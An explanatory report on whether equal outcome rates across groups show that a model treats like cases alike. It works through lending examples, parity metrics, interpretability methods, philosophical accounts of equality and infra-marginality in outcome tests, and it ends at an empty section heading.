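# Can equal outcomes across groups show that a model treats cases alike?

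## Group metrics and the inside of a model

A lender uses a statistical model to decide loan applications, and over a year the model approves exactly half of the men and half of the women who apply. An auditor who compares the approval rates finds nothing wrong, but the equal rates don't show how the model reached its decisions. It may have weighed the same facts in the same way for everyone, or it may have approved men based on their income and women based on how long they had held a job, and the two rates happened to match.

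Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put the principle of treating like cases alike at the core of justice, but thought it empty until someone specifies which similarities count. Applying the principle to models is harder in practice because auditors often see only the decisions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. Judging that warning requires some terms from the statistics of group comparisons and from the study of what neural networks compute.

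### A loan table and a rule

Suppose that two groups each have 100 loan applicants, half of whom would repay. The lender knows whether each applicant has a steady income and whether they have been in their job for a long time. The counts are the same in both groups.

| Applicant has | Would repay | Would not repay | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income and long tenure | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Steady income only | 8 | 8 | 16 |
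| Long tenure only | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Neither | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Let Rule 1 approve everyone with a steady income, whatever their tenure and whatever their group. It approves 32 + 8 = 40 of the people who would repay and 2 + 8 = 10 of those who would not. Four rates follow, identical in the two groups:

- The selection rate, the share of all applicants whom the lender approves, is 50/100, or 50%.
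- The true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the lender approves, is 40/50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate, the share of non-repayers whom the lender approves, is 10/50, or 20%.
- The share of approved applicants who repay, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is 40/50, or 80%.

Tenure predicts repayment exactly as well as income does in this table, so a lender who approved applicants based on tenure instead would get the same four rates. The second and third rates depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the table shows but a real lender never learns.

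### Metrics that compare groups

A parity test compares a model's outcome rates or error rates between groups. In the formulas, A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not depend, and a and b are two groups it defines. Y is the true outcome (1 if the person repays), Ŷ is the decision (1 if the lender approves), and P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the lender approves.

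Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Rule 1 satisfies statistical parity, at 50% for each group. The formula does not use the true outcome. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give this as a reason the metric is widely used in practice, where reliable records of true outcomes are scarce.

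The impact ratio uses the same two rates and divides one by the other. For hiring tools, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) define it as

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

If an employer's tool selects 40 of 100 Hispanic women, their selection rate is 40%. If the most selected category has a rate of 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.8, which is also the threshold for the "80% rule" in American legal writing on discrimination. For Rule 1, the ratio is 1. A ratio and a difference can give different impressions of the same gap. Rates of 4% and 5% differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is also 0.8. In American lending, the measure is called the adverse impact ratio. In *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, Caro,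 Gillis and Nelson (2025) criticise enforcement there for concentrating on approval rates and loan terms while neglecting how accurate the predictions are for each group.

Accuracy comes in with equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed because they found demographic parity both too weak and too strong. It is too weak in that a lender could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages matched. They add that this can come about without any intent, when the training data hold few examples from one group. It is too strong in that even a flawless predictor fails it whenever the groups really do repay at different rates. Equalized odds therefore compares people who share a true outcome:

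P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 1, this means equal true positive rates across groups, and when y = 0, it means equal false positive rates. Rule 1 meets both conditions, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. A common relaxation, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

Calibration concerns scores. Many models output a number S between 0 and 1, an estimated chance of repayment, which a cut-off then turns into a decision. The condition, as given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is

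P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance whoever carries it. Strictly, the formula secures only that 0.7 means the same chance in both groups; for that chance to be 70%, the scores must match the observed frequencies as well. A lender could build such a score from the loan table by giving each applicant the repayment rate of their row: 32/34, or 0.94, for people with both advantages, 0.5 for people with one, and 2/34, or 0.06, for people with neither.

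Rule 1 outputs only yes or no. For such a decision, the nearest counterpart to calibration is predictive parity, which means an equal positive predictive value in each group. Rule 1 satisfies it, with a value of 80% in both groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cautions against treating the two as interchangeable. A score can be calibrated in both groups without giving predictive parity. If the cut-off is 0.5 and everyone above it scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, then 90% of approved applicants repay in the first group and 60% in the second.

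### Why the table has equal base rates

The base rate is the share of a group with the favourable true outcome, here 50% for both groups. Had the base rates differed, no useful rule could have passed every test at once. Bargh and colleagues give a short proof for demographic parity and equalized odds. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The selection rate is then

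p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

which for Rule 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only when the base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the model approves repayers no more often than non-repayers, as a coin toss would.

Their hypothetical bank shows how large the conflict can get. It receives mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 200 of whom would. A classifier with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young. If the bank instead preselects 30% of each group and keeps the TPR at 70%, the FPR is 10% for the experienced workers and about 26% for the young.

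Predictive parity has the same problem, and it was central to the best-known dispute over a risk score. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. The developer answered that the scores predicted equally well for both groups. As Grazioso and colleagues explain, both statements can be true when base rates differ. The loan table removes this conflict, so it is the most favourable case for parity tests, and anything they miss there can't be explained by having to choose between metrics.

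Real data rarely produce exact equality, so an auditor also sets a tolerance. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as fair when the estimated difference in selection rates lies within a band around zero. In a small audit, the sample size matters more than the width of the band. With 100 applicants per group and a true approval rate of 50% in both, chance alone produces a gap of seven percentage points or more about a third of the time.

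### Proxies

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not stop a model from depending on it. A proxy is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute, such as a postcode or the name of a college. A model trained on biased records can pick up the bias through a proxy. Hardt and colleagues call ignoring the attribute "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for this reason.

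SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for a software library that explains model outputs, uses a simulation to show how errors in training labels can produce a gap between groups. It generates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default is unrelated to sex, then falsifies the training labels so that 30% of women appear as defaulters instead of the correct 40%. A model that learns from four features unrelated to sex, including job history and late payments, shows no significant gap between men and women, because its inputs don't allow it to reproduce the error. A gap appears when the model is also given a purchase score for an invented brand, which tends to be higher for women.

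The loan table contains no proxy for group membership. Income and tenure have the same distribution in both groups, so knowing them doesn't help predict an applicant's group. To use different rules for the two groups, a lender would need the protected attribute itself or another feature that stands in for it.

### Features, layers and activations

So far, this report has considered only the model's decisions. Describing what happens inside it requires a few more terms. A feature is an item of input, such as income. A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, which are the same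 for every applicant, while the activations are computed anew each time. Researchers who study the inside of networks also use "feature" in a second sense. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as a direction in the space of a network's activations, for example one that responds to curves in an image. In lending, the older sense of an item of input is the relevant one.

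Rule 1 fits in a single unit. Code steady income as 1 or 0, and long tenure likewise, and let the unit compute

activation = 1 × income + 0 × tenure

with approval whenever the activation exceeds 0.5. Another network could calculate income plus tenure in one unit and tenure in a second, and subtract the second from the first. It would approve exactly the same people. Two models can thus share a decision rule, the complete mapping from inputs to decisions, and differ in their internal computation, the steps by which they get there. Real networks are far harder to read than either example, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

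Attribution divides a model's output among its input features. Integrated gradients, one such method, tracks how the output changes as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values. It would attribute all of the single unit's output to income and none to tenure.

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to predict some property, such as a person's group, from a model's activations. In the loan table, people with steady incomes mostly have long tenure too, so a probe for tenure on the single unit would be right for 68 of every 100 applicants, even though the weight on tenure is zero.

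A causal intervention changes an activation while the model runs to test whether the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes interventions, which test causes, from probes, which find correlations between internal states and outputs. The most common intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate it on a sound classifier in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They took an activation from an early stage of the network as it processed the noise of a vacuum cleaner and inserted it while the network processed the sound of rain. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer switched from rain to vacuum cleaner. With the loan model, an auditor could copy an activation from the run of an applicant without a steady income into the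 run of an approved applicant and see whether the approval becomes a rejection.

### Answers only, or weights as well

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access gives the auditor access to the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes). Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for anything in between. The methods differ in how much access they require.

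| Method | What the auditor needs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, impact ratio | Decisions and each person's group | Black-box |
| Equalized odds, predictive parity | Decisions, groups and true outcomes | Black-box |
| Calibration | Scores, groups and true outcomes | Black-box, if the model reveals its scores |
| Attribution by Shapley values (averages over many combinations of features) | Answers to many altered inputs | Black-box |
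| Attribution by integrated gradients | Gradients | White-box |
| Probes | Activations for many people, and their groups | Grey-box at least |
| Causal interventions | The ability to overwrite activations during a run | White-box |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, points out that black-box results have the advantage of being faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only for the inputs that somebody tries. If a model takes only group, income and tenure, each with two possible values, an auditor can submit all eight possible inputs and learn the entire decision rule without looking inside the model. But thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations.

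Auditors who need a model's weights can work with them without owning a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's system but cannot take the weights away.

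## Four things that treating two groups alike can mean

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to show. A lender who says that a model treats two groups alike could mean any of four things. Below, x is everything on an applicant's record except their group, and f(x, a) is the model's decision on an applicant in group a with that record.

1. Equal rates: the model approves the same share of each group, or makes errors at the same rate in each.
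2. Equal decisions for matched cases: f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every record x in the lender's files.
3. The same decision rule: f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every record x that could exist, including records that no applicant has yet had.
4. The same internal computation: the model goes through the same steps to get from x to a decision, whichever group the person belongs to.

If a model runs the same computation for both groups, it applies the same rule to both, and so it makes the same decision in matched cases. Using the same rule guarantees equal rates only if the groups have the same mix of records, as they do in the loan table. If only 40 of the 100 people in one group had a steady income, Rule 1 would approve 40% of that group and 50% of the other, even though it would still decide every matched pair alike.

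### Three more lending rules

Rule 2 approves people in group A who have a steady income and people in group B who have long tenure. Tenure predicts repayment as well as income does, so every group metric is the same as under Rule 1. But in each group, 16 people have a steady income without long tenure, and 16 have long tenure without a steady income. Any of these people would get the opposite decision if they switched groups.

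For Rule 3, suppose the lender checks income in two ways, by what applicants declare on the form and by whether their bank statements show regular payroll deposits. Rule 3 approves group A on declared income and group B on payroll deposits. The two sources agree for all 200 people on file, so Rule 3 makes the same decisions as Rule 1, and matched pairs show no difference in treatment. Then a freelancer applies who has a steady income but no payroll deposits, because freelancers bill their clients. Rule 3 would approve this applicant in group A and reject the same applicant in group B. If such people came to make up 10 of every 100 applicants in each group, with the rest unchanged, the approval rates would differ by ten percentage points.

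Rule 4 computes Rule 1 in two ways. The model uses income directly for group A, but for group B it adds income and tenure and then subtracts tenure. Both methods give the same result, so no applicant, real or invented, could get a different decision by changing groups.

| | Equal rates | Matched cases on file | Same decision rule | Same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
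| Rule 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rule 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Who has a complaint

When rates differ, one group gets fewer loans or bears more of the errors, but whether that is unfair depends on the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a gap between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but does not prove it. In her view, fairness requires a decision-maker to weigh each kind of error the same way for everyone, but the ratio can differ even then, because it also depends on base rates. Equal rates also do not protect any particular applicant, because statistical metrics offer guarantees only to the "average" member of a group, as Carey and Wu (2022) point out in *The Fairness Field Guide*.

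If Rule 2 is unfair to anyone, it is unfair to the people who would have been approved in the other group. The 16 people in group B with a steady income and short tenure were refused loans they would have received with the same record in group A, and eight of them would have repaid. The 16 people in group A with long tenure and no steady income were refused loans they would have received in group B. The two sets of refusals offset each other in the approval rates, but that doesn't help the people refused.

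Nobody on file has lost a loan because of Rule 3, so only future applicants, such as the freelancer, seem to have a complaint. But people in group B may already have one, because the lender trusts what group A tells it and checks what group B tells it. They could reasonably resent that even in a year when it changes no decision. Rule 4 will never cause anyone to lose a loan, so if it is objectionable, the reason must be something other than its decisions.

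### The argument from like cases

Those who look beyond outcomes usually rely on an argument of this form:

- A decision-maker should treat like cases alike.
- Two applicants who differ only in their group are alike in every respect that matters for a loan.
- How a decision-maker reaches a decision is part of how it treats a person.
- So a model that reasons differently about two such applicants treats them unfairly, even if it approves both.

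The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces the opening principle to Aristotle, who distinguished numerical equality, in which everyone gets the same amount, from proportional equality, in which people get amounts in proportion to what they are due. Under proportional equality, someone with twice as much of the relevant quality as another person gets twice as much of the good. Aristotle's scheme does not specify which quality is relevant, so an aristocrat and an egalitarian can both accept it.

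Hart also saw this gap in the precept "treat like cases alike", and in "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he adds "and treat different cases differently". He writes that it is not unjust to punish red-haired murderers like any others, but that it would be unjust to treat the sane and the insane alike.

Hart also separates the just application of a rule from the justice of the rule itself. Officials apply a law justly when they apply it to all those, and only those, who meet its terms. They can do this even with an unjust law, such as one that bars Black people from public parks. The distinction matters for automated decisions because applying a rule consistently is easy for a computer. A lender who runs Rule 2 on every applicant applies it impartially, so anyone who objects must object to the rule itself, and must first decide which similarities ought to count.

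The law professor Peter Westen concluded from this that the principle adds nothing. He argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "alike" can only mean alike according to a moral standard. But anyone who has that standard already knows how to treat the people it covers. A lender whose standard is to approve everyone with a steady income can apply it to each applicant without comparing them.

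Rule 2 is a difficult case for Westen. The lender could have judged everyone on income or everyone on tenure, and since the two predict repayment equally well, neither policy would have given anyone much reason to complain. A person in group B has no independent right to an income test and can complain only because group A gets one. Westen could answer that the lender has broken a different standard, that group membership must not affect the decision, and he does accept that some rights involve comparison. That may be logically correct, but it makes little practical difference to an auditor, who can check such a standard only by asking what would have happened to the same applicant in the other group.

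*Equality and the Rule of Law* offers a reading of the principle that fits Rule 2 better. On this reading, the principle applies only to people in certain institutional roles who have already treated some people justly in a certain way. They must then treat others in a similar way. If a loan officer counts as holding such a role and has judged group A fairly on income, the officer must judge group B on income too.

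Westen also assumed that rules are easier to apply than comparisons, which Burton denied in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982). Burton's example is the American constitutional protection of "freedom of speech". A court cannot deduce from those words whether they protect a protester who hangs the governor in effigy. It has to compare the act with a critical speech and with a crime, and judge which it resembles more. Burton concludes that, by Westen's reasoning, rules would be as empty as equality. A lender faces the same difficulty with the freelancer, because the rule "approve people with a steady income" does not settle whether regular invoices are enough like a salary.

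### Differing only in group

Two applicants may not be able to differ only in their group. The philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes comparing matched pairs of people who are similar in everything but the protected attribute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this assumes that race or sex can be isolated from the traits that go with it. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. Suppose a hiring model learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If part of being male, socially, is being steered towards mathematics, then a model that favours mathematics degrees has not ignored sex, even if the sex column is deleted.

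If they are right, the record x in the definitions above already contains part of what makes up group membership, and f(x, a) = f(x, b) guarantees less than it appears to. A lender who judged everyone by postcode would satisfy it. Naftali Weinberger replies that a test can change the signals of race or sex, such as a name, without changing everything that makes up the category. On this view the test still works, but it measures only the response to those signals. The loan table avoids the dispute because it contains no proxies, but few real data sets are free of them.

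### Reasoning as a form of treatment

Research on procedural justice gives the most direct support to the idea that treatment includes how a decision comes about. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how people judge methods of settling disputes, and found that they care about having a say in the process as well as about who wins. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal later listed six rules that people use to judge a procedure, among them consistency across persons and over time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, build on this tradition. They call a model procedurally fair to two groups if similar people in each go through a similar decision process:

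d(Φ(x_i), Φ(x_j)) ≈ 0 whenever x_i and x_j are close

Here x_i and x_j are the records of two people, one from each group, Φ(x) is a description of how the model decides on record x, and d is the distance between two such descriptions. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is finding a suitable Φ. They use feature attributions, which have their own problems.

The psychological findings are about what people accept as fair. They don't show that people are right, or that what holds for a judge who listens to both sides also holds for a formula.

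Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs while its reasoning is "profoundly unfair". In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but it gives more weight to debt for one and to income for the other. The example is persuasive, though perhaps for a simpler reason than they give. If a model weighs debt and income differently by group, its decision rule differs too, and it would normally approve some other applicant, with more debt or less income, in one group and reject the same applicant in the other. Many complaints about unequal reasoning are of this kind, and an auditor could confirm them from decisions alone by trying the right inputs.

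Someone who thinks that only effects matter would reject the premise. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) collects such concerns, including "patterned inequality", in which existing disadvantage causes further disadvantage, and "systemic exclusion", in which the same people lose out in many separate decisions. An essay in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) likewise argues that the important question is whether a procedure sustains patterns that undermine equal status and opportunity in future. People who hold this view need not favour parity tests. The ICML tutorial *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms* warns that nearly all the prominent mathematical definitions of fairness can cause serious harm when developers use them as an objective.

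Even judged only by its effects, Rule 2 is more harmful than its rates suggest. It gives people in group B a reason to stay in jobs they would be better off leaving. If every lender adopted it, people in group B with a good income and a new job could not borrow anywhere. The encyclopedia summarises work on systemic exclusion by Creel and Hellman, who hold that an arbitrary criterion is not a moral problem in itself but can become one when it shuts the same person out of an important opportunity everywhere. On this view, Rule 4 is beyond criticism because it has exactly the same effects as Rule 1.

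Other accounts, including Hellman's requirement to weigh errors equally, concern what the decider gives weight to. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask whether the decider cares equally about each group. Benjamin Eidelson allows decisions based on statistics about groups if the decider also considers how individuals have used their autonomy to set themselves apart. Under these accounts, Rule 3 can be wrong before any freelancer applies, if its designer wrote it out of distrust for group B.

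Accounts of this type are harder to apply when nobody designed the rule. Two columns that agree for every applicant are interchangeable during training, so a model might by accident come to use a different one for each group, without anyone distrusting anybody. But a lender who discovers this and keeps the model has made a choice and can be held responsible for it. On these accounts, a model's inner workings therefore matter mainly when they reflect what people intended, knew about or tolerated.

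### When different reasoning is right

Group membership has been irrelevant to the decision so far, but in medicine it often matters. Suppose a clinic sends patients for a scan if their chance of having a disease is at least 20%. Among patients with chest pain, 30% of men and 10% of women have the disease. Among patients with unusual fatigue, 10% of men and 30% of women have it. A good model would send men for a scan because of chest pain and women because of fatigue. This model has the same form as Rule 2, and it fails a matched-pair test on every patient who has only one of the symptoms. If the clinic made the model pass by using chest pain for everyone, it would scan women at low risk and miss women at high risk.

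The clinic's model is defensible because the same symptoms indicate different levels of risk in men and women. In the loan table, by contrast, income and tenure predict repayment equally well in both groups, so nothing in the data justifies Rule 2. One can also describe the clinic as following a single rule, to scan anyone whose risk is at least 20%. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration on similar grounds, arguing that a risk score should have the same evidential meaning for each group. Whether two patients get "the same rule" therefore depends on whether the rule is described in terms of symptoms or risk, so Hart's question of which resemblances are relevant has to be answered first.

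This lets any lender excuse different treatment by saying that late payments mean something different in group B, and sometimes the data would support that claim. But a real statistical difference doesn't always justify different treatment. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner although some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people consider this fair because it ignores the difference. The law also often forbids such distinctions in lending.

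### Difference awareness in language models

A model that always treated groups identically would make mistakes about the clinic's patients. Earlier research suggested that large language models have roughly this fault, since they do badly on questions where group membership should matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026) that the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer.

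They tested ten models on four sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the correct answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats both groups the same. One question asks whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black or white Americans among postsecondary teachers. The benchmark's answer is Black Americans, who are underrepresented in that job. For sewing machine operators, where representation is fairly balanced, its answer is neither group.

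When the ten models answered directly, they chose the correct group in an average of 24% to 57% of the questions that called for a distinction, depending on the question set. Asking them to think again, in most versions with a reminder to avoid bias, tended to lower their accuracy. On the questions about occupations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 77% to 25%. The averages rose to between 52% and 85% when the researchers split the task into two steps, with each model first stating whether group membership was relevant and then answering.

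Part of that gain came from the models distinguishing between groups by default. On the occupation questions, the average score where a distinction was correct rose from 57% to 85%, but accuracy over the whole set stayed at 55% because the models also drew distinctions where they should not have. Eight of the ten models judged group membership relevant in more than 96% of these questions, when it was relevant in only 50%. Overall accuracy did improve by 11 or 12 points on the sets about harmful stereotypes and offensive phrases, but it barely changed on questions about cultural appropriation.

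Zhang and colleagues also examined the internal units of seven of the models. They kept each question fixed, changed only the label that the model had supposedly chosen in the first step, and noted which units' activations shifted most. Switching off 100 of these units per layer lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points where a distinction was right and by 20 points where equal treatment was right. Switching off the same number of random units lowered it by 1.4 and 0.4 points. With no label in the prompt, the units associated with equal treatment were the more active set in over 70% of questions in six of the seven models. These results are reasonable evidence that the units affect the answers, but weaker evidence that they represent a principle of fairness, since the method picks out any unit that responds to a one-word change in the prompt.

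The benchmark's answers on affirmative action and cultural appropriation are also open to dispute, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with the people who wrote them. The researchers also left out questions that depend on facts about the world, a category that would include the clinic's symptoms. But the study does show a weakness of matched-pair tests. A model that answers "treat both the same" by default will do well on any test that counts every difference between groups as a fault.

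### A difference that changes no decision

Rule 4 is like an office where one clerk adds figures on paper and another uses a calculator. If both always get the right total, it is hard to see who is wronged. Under Rule 4, tenure cancels out and income alone determines the outcome in both groups, so even someone who cares about the weight given to each person's circumstances has little to object to.

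It is also unclear how similar two computations must be to count as the same. Two applicants with different incomes produce different activations in a network, but nobody would call that unequal treatment. An auditor comparing steps therefore has to say which differences are relevant, which is Hart's problem again, applied to the model's computations.

The difference between the two calculations still matters in practice because, although they agree now, they may respond differently when the lender changes the model. Suppose the lender compresses the network to save money, and the weight on the final subtraction for group B falls from 1 to 0.4. A person in group B with long tenure and no steady income then gets 0 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is above the cut-off of 0.5. The model now approves 66 people in group B instead of 50, and half of the additional 16 will not repay. Group A's decisions do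 not change, because its calculation never used tenure. The lender could not have foreseen this by testing the original model's decisions, but might have by examining its steps.

The model's explanations would also differ between groups. If a rejected applicant in group B asks which factors the model used, an explanation that follows its steps will include tenure, but one for a group A applicant with the same record will not. The model must also tell the groups apart before it can run two calculations, which Rule 1 does not need to do. An auditor who found this would have good reason to ask how the model came to use two calculations and to test it again after every update, but would not yet have good reason to accuse the lender of treating anyone unfairly.

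## Why equal rates do not reveal the decision rule

Rule 2, which judges group A on income and group B on tenure, passes every group metric. Within a large class of tests, no better metric exists that would detect it. Hardt and colleagues showed why in the paper where they proposed equalized odds.

### Two lenders with the same statistics

They call a property of a score "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the true outcome Y, the protected attribute A and the score R, that is, on how often each combination of the three occurs. Demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are all oblivious. An auditor can check them without knowing the features, which helps when a company keeps its formula secret.

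For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, eight counts determine the joint distribution. Rules 1 and 2 produce the same eight counts, so every oblivious test gives them the same result.

This example needs two features that happen to be equally useful. Hardt and colleagues constructed a stronger example, in which one lender's best possible score uses group membership and the other's does not. Both lenders serve two groups of equal size, coded A = 1 and A = −1. Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for those who don't.

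In Scenario I, the chance of repaying differs by group:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))

so 88% of the first group repay and 12% of the second. The lender also has a feature X2, such as a record of financial activity, which equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor of repayment combines the two:

R* = A + X2

Two people with the same financial record get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

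In Scenario II, repayment depends only on a feature X3, such as income measured from some midpoint:

P(Y = y | X3 = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx))

The distribution of income differs between the groups. In group a, it is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. The first is centred on a + 1 and has weight 1/(1 + exp(−2a)), and the second is centred on a − 1 and has weight 1/(1 + exp(2a)). The best score is now R* = X3, and people with equal incomes get equal scores whatever their group.

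The joint distribution of Y, A and R* is the same in both scenarios. The proof starts with the distribution of scores within each group. In Scenario I, a member of group a repays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2a)). Those who repay score a + 1 plus noise, and those who don't score a − 1 plus noise. The scores in group a therefore follow the mixture that defines X3.

It remains to show that a given score implies the same chance of repayment. By Bayes' rule, the probability of outcome y for a person in group a with score r in Scenario I is proportional to

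exp(ay) × exp(−(r − a − y)² / 2)

where the first factor comes from the group's repayment rate and the second from the noise. Expanding the square and dropping everything that is the same for y = 1 and y = −1 leaves exp(ay) × exp(yr − ya), which is exp(yr). The group has cancelled out, and the probability of repayment is 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), just as for an income of r in Scenario II.

Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for both lenders, however much data the auditor collects. Rejecting R* means rejecting the lender who went by income, and accepting it means accepting the lender who added points for group membership.

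R* violates equalized odds in both scenarios, and the best score that satisfies it is R* − A. In Scenario I this score equals X2, so the lender meets the criterion by no longer using group membership. In Scenario II it equals X3 − A, so the lender starts using group membership to meet the criterion, and two people with the same income but in different groups get scores two points apart.

Real credit scores behave somewhat like Scenario II. Hardt and colleagues analysed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cut-off. To equalize the true positive rates, a lender using these scores would need a different cut-off for each race. To equalize the false positive rates as well, it would need two cut-offs per race and a lottery for people whose scores fell between them. In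 such data, equal error rates suggest that the lender treats people with the same score differently by race.

Giving the auditor the features does not by itself solve the problem. If a file contains group, financial record and income, and income equals A + X2 in every row, both formulas fit the scores perfectly. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proved that, even with the features, no criterion based on the joint distribution can determine in general whether group membership influences a score in a way that no acceptable feature explains. The proof relies on influences that cancel exactly, which statisticians often assume does not happen. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors, and the score X3 − A is an example.

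### Equal hit rates and unequal thresholds

Economists faced a related problem when testing human decisions for bias. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about each group succeed. If police searches of one group find contraband less often, officers are presumably searching that group on weaker suspicion.

| Group | Share of group | Chance of carrying contraband | Searched |
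|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half | 20% | Yes |
| A | Half | 60% | Yes |
| B | Half | 30% | No |
| B | Half | 40% | Yes |

Searches find contraband 40% of the time in both groups, so the outcome test finds no bias. But the police search people in group A who have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and do not search people in group B who have a 30% chance. The hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while the threshold concerns only the least suspicious person officers would still search. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem.

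The search rates differ here, at 100% and 50%, which might alert an auditor. But suppose group A also contained an equal number of people with a 5% chance, whom the police never search. The police would then search half of each group and have a hit rate of 40% in both, but the thresholds would still be different.

The outcome test can also indicate bias where there is none. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If white drivers have a chance of either 1% or 75%, and Black drivers either 1% or 50%, the hit rates are 75% and 50%, even though the officers apply the same threshold to both groups. In another of their examples, each group's search rate and hit rate are the same in two situations, but a different group faces the lower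 threshold in each.

They solve this by estimating the thresholds and the spread of risk together. Using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina, they estimated that officers searched white drivers once the chance of contraband reached 15%, Asian drivers at 13%, Black drivers at 7% and Hispanic drivers at 6%. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The estimated thresholds, 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, suggested bias against Black drivers.

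This method must use assumptions to fill in missing information. Four racial groups and 100 departments give 800 observed rates but 1,200 unknowns, because each combination of group and department has a threshold and two numbers describing the spread of risk. Simoiu and colleagues assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, whose shape combines a contribution from the driver's race with one from the department. They concede that it is difficult to know for sure which test is right about Raleigh.

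*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the same problem affects error rates. A lender who applies one risk cut-off to everyone will usually have different false positive rates in groups whose risks are spread differently. Calibration does not guarantee like treatment either. A bank could score applicants on their neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

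### Opposite gaps that cancel

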